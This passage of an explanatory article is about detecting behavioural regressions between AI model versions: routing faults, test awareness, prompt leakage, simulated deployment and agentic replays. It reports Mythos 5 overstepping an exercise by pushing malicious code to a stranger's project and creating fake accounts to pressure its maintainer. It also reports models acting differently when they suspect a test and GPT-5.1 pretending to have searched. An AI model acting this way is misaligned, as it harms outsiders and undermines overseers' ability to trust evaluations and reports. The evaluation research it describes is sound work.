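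Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small groups. It said its evaluations had missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and varied by type of hardware, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

A same-version comparison is the right tool for this kind of fault. Because the model had not changed, any difference beyond the usual noise would have pointed to the equipment or software. But the tester would have needed answers archived before 5 August, because an archive made later that month might already have contained the fault, like a reference image that contains the supernova.

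Even with a good archive, the average grade would have been a poor detector. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passes 80% of prompts, and its pass rate is 10 percentage points lower on misrouted requests. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 1.6 points, and a tester would need about 5,000 independent answers from each period for that drop to be twice its standard deviation. If only 0.8% are misrouted, the average falls by 0.08 points, and the tester would need about two million answers from each period.

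The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. A tester using one account could therefore have sent thousands of prompts and missed the fault. If each account had an independent 0.8% chance of being affected, a tester would have needed 373 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected account. At 16%, the tester would have needed only 18.

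The stray characters should have been far easier to find. Thai characters almost never appear in normal English answers, so a simple text search could have revealed the fault from a handful of cases. A grader that checked only the final answer would have missed them, and a tester might have dismissed them as a glitch, even though users were receiving them too.

The tests have to go through the same service that customers use, because a separate test server could have given perfect answers throughout August.

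### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a supernova's brightness doesn't depend on whether a telescope is pointing at it. Two versions of a model can therefore behave the same in the test but differ in normal use, or the reverse.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 the task of retrieving hidden data from a simulated computer network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure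 its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulated replay of that run and a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts to break into it. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when a model did not try, why it stopped.

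| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
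| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Sampling noise cannot explain the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. However, the newer Anthropic models were better at identifying the purpose of the test when asked. They also considered in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. In the replay, models that suspected such a test generally did not attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

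A simple model shows how much suspicion could matter. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model attacks when it suspects nothing, and $s$ the share in which it suspects a test. If it never attacks when it suspects one, then

$$\text{measured attack rate}=(1-s)\,a$$

Some real improvement seems likely, because suspicion alone could explain the whole drop only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in almost every run, whether or not it wrote this down. If it would still attack in 60% of the runs where it suspected nothing, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. Suspicion in half the runs would leave a rate of 30%. But the size of the real improvement is very uncertain. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the others would be 3%, ten times the published figure.

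A different suspicion can have the opposite effect, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, but the target was a real person.

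### Prompts that leak into training

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the prompts. If someone publishes a prompt set and its answers online, both may end up in a later version's training data. Developers may also train on prompts that an earlier version failed, which can fix those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

Suppose the old version passes 80% of 1,000 prompts, and 100 of these then leak into the new version's training. The new version passes all 100, but its pass rate on the other 900 has dropped to 78%. Its overall score is 80.2%, so the tester sees a slight improvement even though the model has got worse. Running both versions again wouldn't reveal the error, because the new version would pass the leaked prompts every time.

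A tester who has access to the old version can check for leakage by writing fresh prompts of the same kind and giving them to both versions. If the new version does better than the old one on the original prompts but not on the fresh ones, leakage is a likely explanation. Keeping part of the prompt set private also helps, but anyone testing a closed model has to send the prompts to its provider.

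### Prompts from real conversations

Using real user prompts can reduce both recognition and gaps in coverage. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. The records already contained the old model's reply, which served as a reference answer.

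The simulated conversations looked much less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from normal use, it classified 98.9 to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The simulation also predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all the misbehaviours OpenAI tracked, including some that had no difficult-prompt test, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

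The simulation was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it gave better estimates for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour than assuming the previous model's rates, and on average over all 20 it was no better.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded conversations again and compared the results with its replies in real use. Most of the largest errors still appeared, so they came from differences between the test system and the real one rather than from using another model's conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

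The team's worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", a regression described in the same 2026 paper. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers found afterwards that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed this before release. But for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Even at the higher rate, a tester with 2,000 replies would have had only a 51% chance of seeing at least one case.

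A sample of real conversations can also miss rare harms. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling high-risk conversations and then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This wouldn't cover uses that people discover only after the release.

User requests also change over time, so the prompts can become outdated. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from system prompt changes, but recent conversations are probably a better guide than old ones.

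Outsiders rarely have access to such records, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using it, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their estimates of how often models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

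Testers who write their own scenarios can still check them against real records. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used real programming sessions from inside Anthropic to judge how realistic their scenarios were. They also distinguished between models that mentioned a possible test unprompted and models that recognised one only when asked. They concluded that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable.

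### Long tasks that diverge

Many models now work as agents, taking dozens or hundreds of actions to complete one task. Subtracting one such run from another is difficult because each action affects what the model sees next. Suppose the old version starts by reading an error log and the new one starts by reinstalling a program. By the tenth step, one may be editing a file that no longer exists in the other run, so a tester would learn very little from comparing their tenth actions.

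Runs of two versions diverge quickly even when the versions behave similarly. If the versions choose the same action 95% of the time at each step, only 8% of paired runs will still match after 50 steps, and almost none will after 200. Two runs of an unchanged version also diverge.

The simplest solution is to run both versions many times from the same starting point and compare how the runs end, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in their 100 scenarios. This lets each version follow its own path, but two versions can reach the same outcome for importantly different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a delivery rate of 0%, so subtraction shows no difference between them. Yet Opus 5.5 usually stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 usually stopped because of practical obstacles and might behave much worse without them.

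Run limits can also affect the outcome. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its text in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% might have been higher in a longer test. The researchers partly addressed this by recording five stages of an attack, from investigating an outsider to delivering the code. These stages are a rough form of registration, because the tester can compare how far two runs got even if they took different routes.

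The alternative is to save one situation and have both versions continue from it. In their replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues started from a summary of Mythos 5's work just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced text that misleadingly described the targets as simulated and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the accounts belonged to real people and were out of scope. They then ran each model 25 times from that point at each of nine levels of clarification. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet.

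With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. It still did so in three of 25 runs when the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack. But when the researchers stopped and asked it whether attacking would harm real people, it usually answered correctly once they had added about four clarifications. A prompt set of such questions would therefore have missed the dangerous behaviour and given Mythos 5 a good score.

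Some other models also did much worse in the replay than in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack from the saved situation, although they tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of the scenarios. One reason is that the replay counted preparations as continuing the attack, while the scenario figure counted only attempts to deliver the code. Another may be that the replay put each model in the middle of an attack that it might never have started.

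The two methods therefore measure different things. For a given dangerous situation,

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{reaching it})\times P(\text{harm once there})$$

The overall rate of harm is the probability that a model reaches a dangerous situation multiplied by the probability that it causes harm once there. A replay measures only the second probability. Suppose the old version reaches the situation in 20% of runs and causes harm in half of those, for an overall rate of 10%. The new version reaches it in only 1% of runs but causes harm in 90% of those, for an overall rate of 0.9%. Outcomes have improved greatly, but a replay would show a serious regression, with harm rising from 50% to 90%. That regression matters if users often give the model tasks that start in that situation.

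A replay also needs a realistic copy of everything the agent can affect. Williams and colleagues tested a simulator for this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. It could use the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model, given the real continuation and the simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The simulation becomes less reliable when the new model takes a very different path, because the original session then contains fewer useful responses.

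A tester who saves situations only from the old version's runs will miss dangerous situations that only the new version gets into. It is better to save situations from both versions' runs and run both versions from each one. If the new version causes harm only in situations it created itself, the regression lies at least partly in how it got there, so the tester should look at its earlier actions.
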